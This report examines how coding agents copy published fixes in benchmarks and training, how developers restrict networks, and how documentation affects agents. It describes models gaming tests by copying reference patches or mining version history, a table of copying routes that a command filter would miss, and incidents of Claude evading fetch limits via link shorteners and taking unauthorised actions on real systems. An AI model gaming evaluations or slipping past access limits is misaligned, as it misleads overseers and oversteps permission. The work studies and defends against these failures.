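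Nobody can yet say how much agents lose by searching too little and how much by searching poorly. Measuring this would require the further condition proposed for the direct test, in which the right page is pasted into the prompt. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks by default, 50% when told to search, and 65% when given the right page. Searching too little would then account for about 10 percentage points and searching poorly for up to 15, including cases where the search engine never returned the page. Every run would also need the same general instructions about testing, and a filter that blocks the reference fix on every route to the web.

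Whether more searching improves the code affects which remedy is worth trying. If an agent can search well but rarely does, a sentence in its prompt telling it to search may be enough. If it relies on help pages for the wrong version, it needs either better sources, such as an index of documentation matched to the installed packages, or training on real pages to learn which ones to reject.

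## How agents use an open network to copy existing fixes

Developers block network access during training mainly because agents use it to find the reference fix instead of writing one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 has to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The agent searches the project's version history and finds a later commit (a recorded change) that fixes the bug. It checks that its own copy of the code lacks the change, concludes that it needs to implement it, and writes a patch that matches the maintainers' patch, including the explanatory comment.

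An engineer at work might reasonably copy an existing fix because the maintainers have already reviewed it. In a test or training task, however, the score should reflect whether the agent can repair the bug itself.

In this example the agent never left its own machine, so closing the network would not have stopped it.

### Copying in tests

Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding agents, published an audit of copying in June 2026. Jain describes how a model reviewed 731 rollouts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on repair tasks from public repositories in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The auditing model was given the task and the rollout but not whether the patch had passed. It found that the agent had copied the merged fix or the repaired file from the web almost word for word in 57% of rollouts, and had extracted the fix from the local version history in 9%.

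Cursor then reran its tests in a stricter harness. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked all network access except to approved package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
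| Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 8 to 9 points at its two highest effort settings and 4 to 5 at the others. Cursor saw more attempts to copy existing fixes when it told the model in the prompt to keep working without stopping.

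A model that shows only a small loss may still copy fixes. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each used the version history to copy the fix in over 12% of the SWE-bench Pro rollouts it reviewed. Opus 4.6 may have copied fixes that it could also have written itself.

Agents often copy existing fixes when they have open network access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. Similarly, Cursor found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, roughly 400 tasks, but solved only about 100 fewer tasks in the strict harness.

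Telling agents not to copy doesn't reliably stop them. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 26 combinations of agent and model on tasks that required rewriting a feature removed from a project. The prompt prohibited retrieving the original implementation, but the network was open and the version history was intact. Agents retrieved the implementation in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs. A run counted only if the agent had seen the removed code or something derived from it. Reading the current project or installing its declared dependencies did not count.

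Most of that copying came from version history, whereas in Cursor's audit Opus 4.8 copied mostly from the web. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which version history was also the main source. The agent, running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, copied fixes in 19 of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks. It found the fix in the history in 17 attempts and fetched source code over the network in 7, so some attempts used both. An agent that finds the answer on its own disk has no reason to search the web, so its low number of web searches is weak evidence of how willing it is to search.

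Capable models also differ in how often they copy. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with a confirmed case of deliberate exploitation. That share rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons cover only 36 to 104 tasks each, and the models did not all have the same access to the network and the version history. Still, the drop between the two Fable models is too large for the choice of tasks to explain, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

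Opus 5 rarely copied from the web either. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, the model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 rollouts and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Neither they nor Luo and colleagues report whether agents that copied less also made fewer honest lookups.

### Copying in training

Copying an existing fix during a test inflates one score. During training, it also earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to copy again.

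General Reasoning repeatedly audited the 147 environments it used to train Avalon-M1 during the run. *Avalon-M1* describes one audit of OpenSWE, a collection of repository repairs. The company had already removed the later history from these tasks, but in 24 of 66 sessions, agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned a mean reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. They collected about 87% of all the reward, so the model was learning mostly from copied work. In SWE-rebench V2, another collection, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards. The company presents these as representative cases of a problem it had found, not as estimates of how often agents copy across all environments.

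*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also reports that agents downloaded the repaired source code during training, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) calls solution leakage a recurring failure in repository repair. Both projects then restricted network access. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents mainly copied from version history and other copies of the code on the machine, which closing the network would not have prevented.

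Liu and colleagues measured how quickly such a habit can form by training a 9-billion-parameter model on projects whose later history, including the fix, was still on the machine. The share of rollouts containing a Git command that reached past the current commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Rollouts with such a command earned 0.30 more reward on average.

Searching the history for the fix raised the reward a great deal, so it became nearly universal. This is the mechanism described earlier for the loss of lookups, working in the opposite direction. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can quickly change how often an agent consults a source, but the change here was an increase, and the source was local history.

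It also suggests that training on an open network wouldn't necessarily teach an agent to read documentation. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task on an open network. In three, it copies the existing fix and passes. In the other five, it tries to write its own fix and fails, including one attempt where it read the right documentation but made a mistake in the code. Under the group-relative formula given earlier, each copied success gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. Training then discourages everything the agent did in the failed attempts, including reading the documentation. Training on an open network where fixes can be copied could therefore make an agent less likely to read documentation.

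Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can correct an inflated test score by tightening the harness, but has to retrain a model that has learned to copy. Closing the network afterwards doesn't stop such a model from trying. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested on a sealed machine still looked for an existing answer, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled.

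### How much of a lower score is due to copying

Most of Opus 4.8's 14-point loss is real, because chance accounts for about 4 points either way with 731 tasks. But the strict harness changed several things at once, so the loss can't be read as the share of tasks the model could solve only by copying.

Restricting network access blocked legitimate lookups as well as searches for existing fixes. An agent that could reach only package registries could not open a library's website or read a discussion of a similar bug in another project. Some tasks also depend on the web for part of the problem statement. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes tests run without web access and notes that some issues contain links or images the agent can't open. The researchers accepted this loss because they considered leakage the greater risk.

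Some tests also need network access. When Liu and colleagues blocked it on SWE-bench Verified, nine of the 500 tasks could no longer be graded because their tests contact outside websites and time out regardless of what the agent submits. Counting those tasks as failures would lower every model's score by up to 1.8 points for reasons unrelated to copying or lookups.

Faulty tasks also distort the comparison. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found serious flaws in 27% of tasks by automated analysis and 34% by human review. In some of these tasks, the tests require a detail that is missing from the task description. An agent gets that detail right if it copies the reference fix, but may fail if it writes its own correct fix. Part of Opus 4.8's loss could therefore come from tasks where copying was almost the only way to pass.

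*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) offers a cleaner measure because it changed only the version history. It tested eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without the commits made after each task's starting point. No model scored higher without them. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The agents had the same web access in both conditions, so losing legitimate web lookups can't explain these drops. With 300 tasks, though, the smaller drops could be due to chance.

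For web copying, the closest equivalent is *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a repaired version of the benchmark whose developers blocked code-hosting sites and hid leftover test files. Dan and colleagues report that under these conditions 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. Blocking code hosts leaves many documentation sites open, so copying is a more likely explanation for these losses than for those in Cursor's harness. But code hosts also hold manuals, changelogs and issue threads that an agent could use legitimately.

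Separating the effect of copying from that of honest lookups would require a third harness, between Cursor's ordinary and strict ones, that blocks the reference fix and all copies of it but leaves the rest of the web open. The drop in score from the ordinary harness to the filtered one would mainly measure copying. Any further drop from the filtered harness to the strict one would measure how much honest lookups had helped, provided that the tests themselves could still reach the network.

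On SWE-bench Pro, that further drop would probably be small for the strongest models. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, then tested agents that could reach only the server running their own model. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 97.5%. Some of these solutions may come from memory, because the fixes were public before the models were trained. But since these agents can solve nearly all the tasks without documentation, the tasks can't be used to test whether they consult it too little. Cursor keeps a separate benchmark built from non-public repositories, partly so that agents can use their tools as they would in real work.

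### Searching for a patch and reading documentation

The copying results show that these agents were willing and able to find a useful page, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that agents have lost all inclination to search. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in more than half of its rollouts, and agents in the Avalon-M1 environments turned to GitHub when the local history no longer contained the answer.

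That doesn't rule out offline training as a cause of too little searching. Anthropic has not said how much of Opus 4.8's coding practice took place without a network, so we can't conclude from its readiness to search that the habit survives offline training. The model may have learned to search for fixes in training environments where they were available. Gui takes a similar view of copying in general but did not test it by training a model.

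Finding a patch is also easier than reading documentation, and it helps the agent more. Searching for the issue's wording or the project's name leads almost directly to the right page. Because the patch was written for the same code, the agent can apply it with little thought and without judging whether it fits the project's version, which raises the chance of passing almost to 1. A migration guide helps less, and less reliably, because the agent has to find the relevant line and adapt its own code. Two of the failed BeyondSWE searches described earlier went wrong at this stage, when the agents relied on a page that was too general or meant for another version.

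The two kinds of search can also start for different reasons. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a tool for processing data, using the copy installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the bug, so the error didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the problem and began to search for the fix. With the changed payment unit, the agent gets no such clue, so it has no reason to search unless it suspects its own knowledge.

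The shop's code is private, so nobody has published a fix for it. An agent used to searching for finished patches might look for one, find nothing, and go back to working from memory. Or it might find the migration guide while searching and use it. The audits don't show which is more likely, because they classify rollouts by whether the agent obtained the answer and don't count the documentation it read.

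The existing records could supply part of that count. Wang and colleagues' initial scan flagged about a quarter of their runs for suspicious steps, such as requests to code hosts or installations of particular package versions. A language model then read the flagged runs and confirmed copying in 16% of all runs. In the other flagged runs, roughly 9% of the total or more than 400, an agent did something suspicious without obtaining the answer. Some of these were probably failed attempts to copy and others ordinary engineering work. Sorting them would show how often agents consulted outside sources for help writing their own fixes.

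## How developers restrict the network in training and what they say it costs

To stop agents from copying published fixes, developers can block network access, filter it, or leave it open and cancel the reward for copied work. These choices give agents very different amounts of documentation to practise on. Developers explain at some length why they restrict access, and some publish how often agents still copy. None of the reports discussed here shows how much worse the finished agent becomes at looking things up, or at tasks that depend on it.

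### Closing the network

Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.6* for coding in containers isolated from the network, so that agents could not reach the published fix or other versions of a package that might contain it. It left dependencies installed so that agents could rebuild a project offline, but removed build logs, leftover patches and caches that could reveal the answer. It also told agents not to retrieve existing solutions. Before training, another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi repaired the environments until that agent found no more. During training, a grading model set the reward to zero for confirmed copying, which stayed below 2% of rollouts.

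Some of the behaviour that Xiaomi classifies as cheating would be ordinary research in a real job, where an engineer with the broken payments code would open a changelog and an issue tracker. One agent, repairing a testing tool called pytest, decides to "check the pytest changelog or GitHub" for a newer fix, then installs a later release and reads its source. Another reads the change history of a ticket in Django's issue tracker. Xiaomi had good reason to stop both agents, because they were looking for the answer to the task itself.

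Xiaomi also trained the model against such steps by writing examples in which the model recognises its reasoning as faulty, revises the step and continues from the task description. It included these examples in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and found that they improved the model's alignment. The examples could also teach the model to avoid changelogs and issue trackers in general, especially if the corrected reasoning doesn't explain that the problem is copying. Counting legitimate lookups before and after mid-training would show whether that happened.

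Copies of the answer can remain on the machine even when the network is closed. When Wang and colleagues tested agents with an open network, some recovered the missing code from installed packages, including a package in the Python environment of the agent's harness. For training, the researchers block internet and package-manager commands.

### Letting packages through

Liu and colleagues block direct outbound traffic by default but let agents install packages through a proxy, a server that fetches them on the agent's behalf. They enforce the block in the network itself because an agent can read and change the proxy settings on its own machine. When a sandbox starts, it tries to connect to three cloud addresses that should be unreachable, and the rollout fails if any connection succeeds.

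Such checks are useful because safeguards can fail unnoticed. Liu and colleagues found that one of their earlier runs had gone 240 training steps without later version history being removed. How reliable a developer's statement that training was sealed is therefore depends on how well the developer checked.

In the payments example, a package proxy would let the agent install version 5 but not open the migration guide. Package access can also let an agent copy the answer, as Xiaomi's pytest agent did through an ordinary installation. A proxy could prevent this by refusing later releases of the project under repair while still serving its dependencies.

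### Blocking particular commands

The Qwen team considered closing the network completely but rejected the idea. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* calls it "not reasonable" because agents legitimately need a connection to set up environments, retrieve documentation and install packages. This is the clearest statement from a developer that agents lose something they need without network access, but the team gives no measurement to support it.

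Their filter blocks any tool call that contains both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. They added it because agents kept finding new ways to reach the fix after the team had removed the links to GitHub and the later history. After inspecting rollouts by hand, they concluded that the filter had effectively eliminated copying, but they did not publish a copying rate.

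Xiaomi's five published examples of copying, or of preparing to copy, show what a rule like this could miss:

| What the agent did | Would the rule, as described, stop it? |
|---|---|
| Installed a later release of pytest and read its source | No, because the command has no link or listed keyword |
| Downloaded a newer Astropy file from GitHub's address for raw files | Only if the rule recognises that address |
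| Cloned the current Matplotlib repository | Yes |
| Read the change history of a Django ticket | Probably not, because the tracker is not a repository |
| Asked the package manager which versions of Sphinx exist | No |

The Qwen team lists its links and keywords only as examples, so the actual rule may block more than these. It may also block legitimate work. If it covers every repository and not just the one under repair, an agent could not use `curl` to read a migration guide that the payments library's maintainers keep on GitHub.

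Filters that look for known addresses can also miss shortened links, which hide the address unless the filter checks where they lead. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

IQuest Research, the developer of *IQuest-Q1* (2026), bases its blocking rules on copying it has already observed. For repository repairs, it installs hooks in the Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode harnesses. These small programs check tool calls before they run. Agents can still access legitimate dependencies, and they receive a message when a hook blocks something. This could help them learn that copying the fix is forbidden but other lookups are allowed.

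Some of IQuest's tasks run offline, with local stand-ins for outside services. The stand-ins make these tasks solvable without internet access, but they can also remove the reason to look anything up. For example, a stand-in for the payment company's server could show the agent that an amount of 20 produces a charge of twenty cents, and the agent could then correct the code without reading any documentation.

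### Cancelling the reward for copied work

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, scan the complete rollout for signs that the agent retrieved the fix: searches for the target repository, attempts to clone it, patch downloads and requests for the exact commit that contains the fix. A confirmed case scores zero and still counts as an attempt.

Zhao and colleagues state this scoring rule for tests. They say their safeguards protect both training and evaluation, but they don't say whether the scan also changes the training reward. Their agents presumably have some network access, since an agent without any could not retrieve anything from outside.

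A scan used in training could protect honest lookups better than a closed network does. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Three copy the fix and pass, one reads the documentation and passes, and four fail. If all four passes count, the group-relative formula given earlier assigns each of them an advantage of +1. If the scan sets the reward for the three copied passes to zero, the attempt that read the documentation gets +2.65 and every other attempt gets −0.38, so the update strongly favours using the documentation. Xiaomi's grader makes the same kind of correction, but an agent in an isolated container could not have opened the documentation page.

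It can be difficult for the scan to distinguish copying from research. An agent might search the project's issue tracker to understand a bug and then write its own fix. If the scan counts that search as copying, training will discourage a useful habit. Penalizing actual copying causes a milder version of the same problem, because the zero reward applies to the whole rollout, including any legitimate reading of documentation before the copying.

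| Project | What the developer blocks or penalises | What agents can still use | Published evidence on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | The network, at container level | Installed dependencies | Confirmed cases below 2% of rollouts |
| Liu and colleagues | Direct outbound traffic | Packages through a proxy | None found in a sealed test |
| Wang and colleagues | Internet and package-manager commands | Files already on the machine | A retrieval rate for an open network only |
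| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Commands that pair a repository link with a network keyword | Documentation sites and package installation | Manual inspection, no rate |
| *IQuest-Q1* | Attempts to retrieve existing solutions | Legitimate dependencies and task resources | No rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Confirmed retrieval, after the rollout | Probably some of the web | No rate |

### Tasks with no fix to find

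Developers can give agents web access in training without risking this kind of copying if nobody has published the answer to the task. Xiaomi collects development requests from its own employees, for work such as new features, debugging and refactoring, and has agents write tests for them. Such requests are less likely to have a public solution, especially when they concern private code.

Even a newly created task may have its answer online. The Qwen team produced about 800,000 tasks by methods that include inserting bugs into existing open-source projects. No pull request fixes an inserted bug, but an agent can get the answer by downloading the original file, which is still on GitHub.

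For other tasks, the documentation may contain the answer. One of the training sets used for *Rufus-Air* has more than 4,500 command-line tasks synthesised from sources such as Ask Ubuntu and Stack Overflow. A filter that blocks only GitHub would leave those question-and-answer pages open. The training set's creators also made the tasks harder in stages, so the original page may no longer solve the whole task. Still, the example shows that a developer can't always cleanly separate reading help pages from copying a solution.

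A frozen copy of documentation, as proposed earlier for the direct test, avoids some of these problems. The developer would save the manuals, changelogs and issue threads that agents may need, remove pages containing the reference fixes, and give agents a tool to search the rest. Agents could then practise finding and judging pages without internet access, as the AdaSearch models did with their copy of Wikipedia.

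These coding projects do not mention an offline collection of documentation among the safeguards they describe. Building one would take work, because each task needs documentation for the right package versions. The collection would also be tidier than the real web unless the developer deliberately included outdated and irrelevant pages. An agent trained only with correct manuals would get little practice at rejecting, for example, a guide for the wrong version of Django.

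### Teaching search separately

Several developers train models to search the web as well as to code. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding, tool-use and search tasks. In the search tasks, the model sends queries, reads the results and writes an answer. The reward depends mainly on whether the answer is correct, but some tasks also check intermediate results to discourage off-topic searches. The report doesn't specify whether the coding tasks had network access, so the model can't serve as an example of training that combines offline coding with online search.

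*Rufus-Air* describes a training stage for search agents that follows the stage for coding agents. In the coding stage, the model can only run shell commands. The search stage could restore any habit of looking things up that the coding stage had weakened. Testing this would require counting lookups on coding tasks after each stage, but the published results for the coding stage are benchmark scores.

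*IQuest-Q1* shows why separate search training may not carry over to coding. IQuest trained four expert models and used them as teachers for a single student model. One expert covers web search, conversation, reasoning and general work tasks, while the other three concentrate on coding and command-line work.

The student attempts a task, and a teacher assigned to that kind of task evaluates each piece of text the student wrote, including its tool calls. If the student gave a piece of text probability $p$ and the teacher gives it probability $q$, the training signal is

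$$\log\frac{q}{p},$$

limited to a fixed range. The signal is positive when the teacher considers the action more likely than the student did, and negative when it considers it less likely.

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the student has a 2% chance of starting a web search at a given point in a coding task. If the coding teacher assigns the search a 0.5% chance, the signal is $\log(0.25)=-1.39$, and training makes the search less likely. The search expert might assign it 8%, which would give +1.39, but IQuest's method sorts tasks by domain, so the search expert doesn't evaluate coding tasks. The student therefore learns its search habits on coding tasks mainly from coding experts.

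The student could still apply what it learned on search tasks to coding. *IQuest-Q1* scored 85.5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, so it can search well when asked to. That score doesn't measure how readily it would open a migration guide while coding. A developer could test this by giving the search expert some coding tasks, or by training the coding experts on library upgrades that require documentation.

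Xiaomi's reinforcement learning mixture was 68% coding, and the rest was general tool use, visual design, following context and cybersecurity. It had no separate share for web search, although the earlier mid-training data included research tasks. Xiaomi also found that skills carried over well between harnesses. After training in four small harnesses, the model's average score in three others, including Codex and Claude Code, rose from about 50% to 66%. A preference for local work could carry over too, but the experiment measured task completion and not how often the model looked things up.

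### What developers have measured

Most of the published cost figures are for enforcement. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger version of MiMo-V2.6, and 12.7% of that, about $330,000, went to grading. Catching copied work during training cost at most that much, because the grader also judged the quality of solutions. Xiaomi paid for this grading even though the containers were isolated, so closing the network did not remove the need for auditing.

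Training without network access can clearly improve a model's ability to repair code. Liu and colleagues raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%. But they blocked the network in the test as well as in training, so a model that had completely stopped looking things up could have achieved the same score.

### A rough calculation of the trade-off

Compared with a sealed machine, a network connection in training is worthwhile if the lookups it teaches are worth more than the copying it permits. Let $q$ now be the share of real tasks that turn on a lookup. Let $x$ be the additional share of those tasks on which an agent makes the lookup because it trained with documentation available. As before, $p_1-p_0$ is the improvement in the chance of success. On the cost side, let $\lambda$ be the share of training reward that agents earn by copying, $G$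 the improvement in success rate that clean training produces, and $k$ the cost of filtering, expressed in the same units. If copied reward wastes a proportional part of the training, the connection pays when

$$q\,x\,(p_1-p_0) > \lambda G + k.$$

We take the leakage rate, $\lambda$, from the small test by Liu and colleagues described earlier. With the network and version history open, the agent passed 39 of 60 attempts and copied the fix in 19 of those passes, so $\lambda$ is 49%. In the sealed version, it passed 30 and copied none. For $G$, we use the 17.6 points that their smaller model gained from sealed training. For the lookup, we use the payments example, where the chance of success rises from 50% to 95%, and assume that one real task in ten is like it. We ignore $k$ for now.

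A fully open network then causes a loss of 8.6 points, while the benefit would be only 4.5 points even if the agent went from never making the useful lookup to always making it. Filtering out nine copies in ten would change the result a great deal, leaving about two copied passes beside the 30 honest ones and reducing $\lambda$ to 6%.

| Network during training | Cost of copying | Increase in useful lookups needed if 10% of tasks turn on one | If 2% do |
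|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | 8.6 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| Filter misses one copy in ten | 1.06 points | 23 percentage points | Impossible |
| Filter misses one copy in a hundred | 0.11 points | 2.5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |

The result for a fully open network is fairly robust, but the choice between a filtered network and a sealed one depends on $x$. If $x$ is zero, even a perfect filter brings no benefit. A company can estimate the share of tasks that depend on a lookup from its customers' sessions, and it can audit how much copying gets past its filter. To measure $x$, it would have to train matched agents with and without documentation. The zoom experiments suggest that $x$ could be large for a model with weak tool habits and close to zero for one with plenty of earlier practice. Good search training outside coding would also make $x$ smaller if it carries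 over.

The leakage rate could be too high or too low. Most of the copied fixes came from version history, which a developer can remove without restricting network access. The agent might then have turned to the web more often, though. Copying can also become more common during training, as it did in the environments for Avalon-M1, where it earned most of the reward.

The assumption that reward earned by copying wastes a proportional part of the training is also crude. A developer might recover the loss by training for longer, or the model might learn to copy instead of solving problems, which would be worse than wasted training. $G$ also comes from a much smaller model than the leakage rate does. Liu and colleagues saw far less copying in a smaller model, so a developer would need both figures for the model it is training.

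### Closing access for safety

Companies also restrict networks because an agent can do harm on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents the company disclosed in July. The models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them internet access. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

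These incidents happened in tests, but the response extended to training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI are taking measures such as staged releases and pauses in some training. In September, Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the search included reinforcement learning environments. Neither pausing a training run nor searching its records amounts to a permanent rule that coding agents must train offline.

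In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases from tests and internal use in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) says the measure covers all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The reported decision applies to tests, so it doesn't establish that Claude's coding training was offline before October or that it is offline now.

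The safety concern also calls for different restrictions from those that prevent copying. Neither a filter that hides the reference fix nor private tasks with no published answer would stop an agent from submitting a form on a government website. A frozen collection of documentation would address both concerns, because the agent could search and read pages without contacting any real site.

Giving models a stored copy of the web would also help with measurement. Without live web access, Anthropic's evaluations can't record how often a new model would go online to check an unfamiliar library, but they could record how often it searches the copy.

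## How deployed agents can be brought to consult documentation

A team that uses a coding agent can change the prompt, the files on the agent's machine and the rules in the harness, though not how the model was trained to code. These changes can have a large effect. For example, a prompt with instructions to search raised GPT-5.4's BeyondSWE score by 8 points. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that want agents to write correct code for their own products.

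### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, the company behind the Next.js framework, faced a problem much like the online shop's. Next.js 16 had added functions such as `connection()` and `forbidden()` that the models had not seen in training, so agents got them wrong or fell back on older patterns. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026, compares four set-ups on the same tests:

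| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as an optional Agent Skill | 53% |
| The same Agent Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An 8 KB index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

An Agent Skill is a folder of instructions or documentation. The agent at first sees only its name and a short description, and must decide whether to open the rest. AGENTS.md is a text file in the project's main folder that the harness loads into every session.

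Agents left the Agent Skill unopened in 56% of cases. When AGENTS.md included an instruction to use it, they opened it more than 95% of the time, and the pass rate rose by 26 points. The results also depended on how the instruction was worded. An agent told that it must open the Agent Skill read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one test, it wrote the right code for a page but missed a required change to the configuration file. An agent told to explore the project first got both right.

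The index lists the documentation files saved on the machine, and the agent opens the ones it needs. According to Vercel, the index works mainly because the information is already there, so the agent no longer has to decide whether to look something up.

### What the index may have changed

That explanation is only partly right. The index contains file names, not the documentation, so an agent that needs to look up how `forbidden()` works still has to decide to open a file. The index does remove the earlier decision to open the Agent Skill, and it shows the agent on every turn that a relevant page exists.

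The index also came with an instruction to prefer retrieval over what the model remembered from training, which could account for much of the gain. Vercel would have to test the index and the instruction separately to measure the effect of each.

Vercel used its own test suite, which was small. The published percentages fit a suite of 19 tests, so the agent passed nine more tests with the index than with no documentation, and four more than with an Agent Skill it was told to use. If each changed result were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight, and all nine one time in 256. The evidence that the index helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it works better than an Agent Skill the agent has been told to use.

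Chance may also explain why the optional Agent Skill brought no gain. Agents opened it in 44% of cases. If each opening had helped as much as it did under the instruction, the pass rate would have risen by about 12 points, or two tests, and random variation could easily hide a gain that small. Alternatively, agents may have mostly opened the Skill when they didn't need it.

Agents may also have ignored the Agent Skill because the models had little practice with the format, which Anthropic had introduced only in late 2025. Models still differ greatly in how readily they use Agent Skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes agents that checked blockchain programs for flaws and had 83 Agent Skills available. In the same Codex harness, GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in each of 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never opened any.

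A poor description can have the same effect. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla et al., 2026) cites a study of 600 Agent Skills in which the original descriptions of 64 did not lead the agent to open them. Lee and colleagues plan 20,400 trials to measure how descriptions, competing Agent Skills and instructions affect an agent's choice.

Google had much better results with Agent Skills. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes one that lists the current Gemini models and programming libraries and links to their documentation. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, this Skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 117 prompts from 28.2% to 96.6%. The test was narrower than Vercel's, since an answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries. The model also had only two tools, one to open a Skill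 and one to fetch a page, so it had few other options.

In Vercel's experiment, the documentation was on the agent's own machine. An agent can read local files throughout offline training, so failed downloads can't have taught it to ignore this documentation. A general preference for answering from memory could explain why it did, but so could an unfamiliar format. Vercel doesn't name the model it tested, so the 56% can't be traced to any particular kind of training.

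### When more documentation helps

Wix, which makes website-building tools, tested the quality of the information rather than whether agents would open it. Its *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* compares agents given only the company's ordinary documentation, only an improved version, or only Agent Skills and related tools. For the improved version, writers studied the agents' failures and corrected small faults, such as inconsistent field names and a missing installation step.

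On tasks that extended a Wix app, the corrections raised completion from 67% to 87% and cut the use of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by 35%. In a comparison with Agent Skills, improved documentation had the higher completion rate, 85% to 78%. On tasks that used Wix's web interface, both reached 80%, but agents with the documentation finished 31% faster and those with Agent Skills used 29% fewer tokens.

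Errors in the Agent Skills caused much of the difference. One Skill left out a line from a code sample, and the agent used 39% more tokens trying to make the code build. Accurate Agent Skills cut token use by 30% to 50%. Wix also found that agents followed an official procedure so closely that they explored less and missed simpler solutions.

These results are better evidence of which corrections are worth making than of exact success rates. Wix asked each agent to judge whether it had completed its task, and the writers corrected the documentation after seeing where agents failed on the same tasks. If every task ran three times in each of the three conditions, there were only about 28 tasks.

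Independent studies of instruction files have found smaller effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less-known ones. Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the well-known projects and 2 points on the others. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but model-written files increased costs by 20% to 23%.

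The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the project. But most of the information in the files was already elsewhere in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the other documentation and retested three of the agents, model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average.

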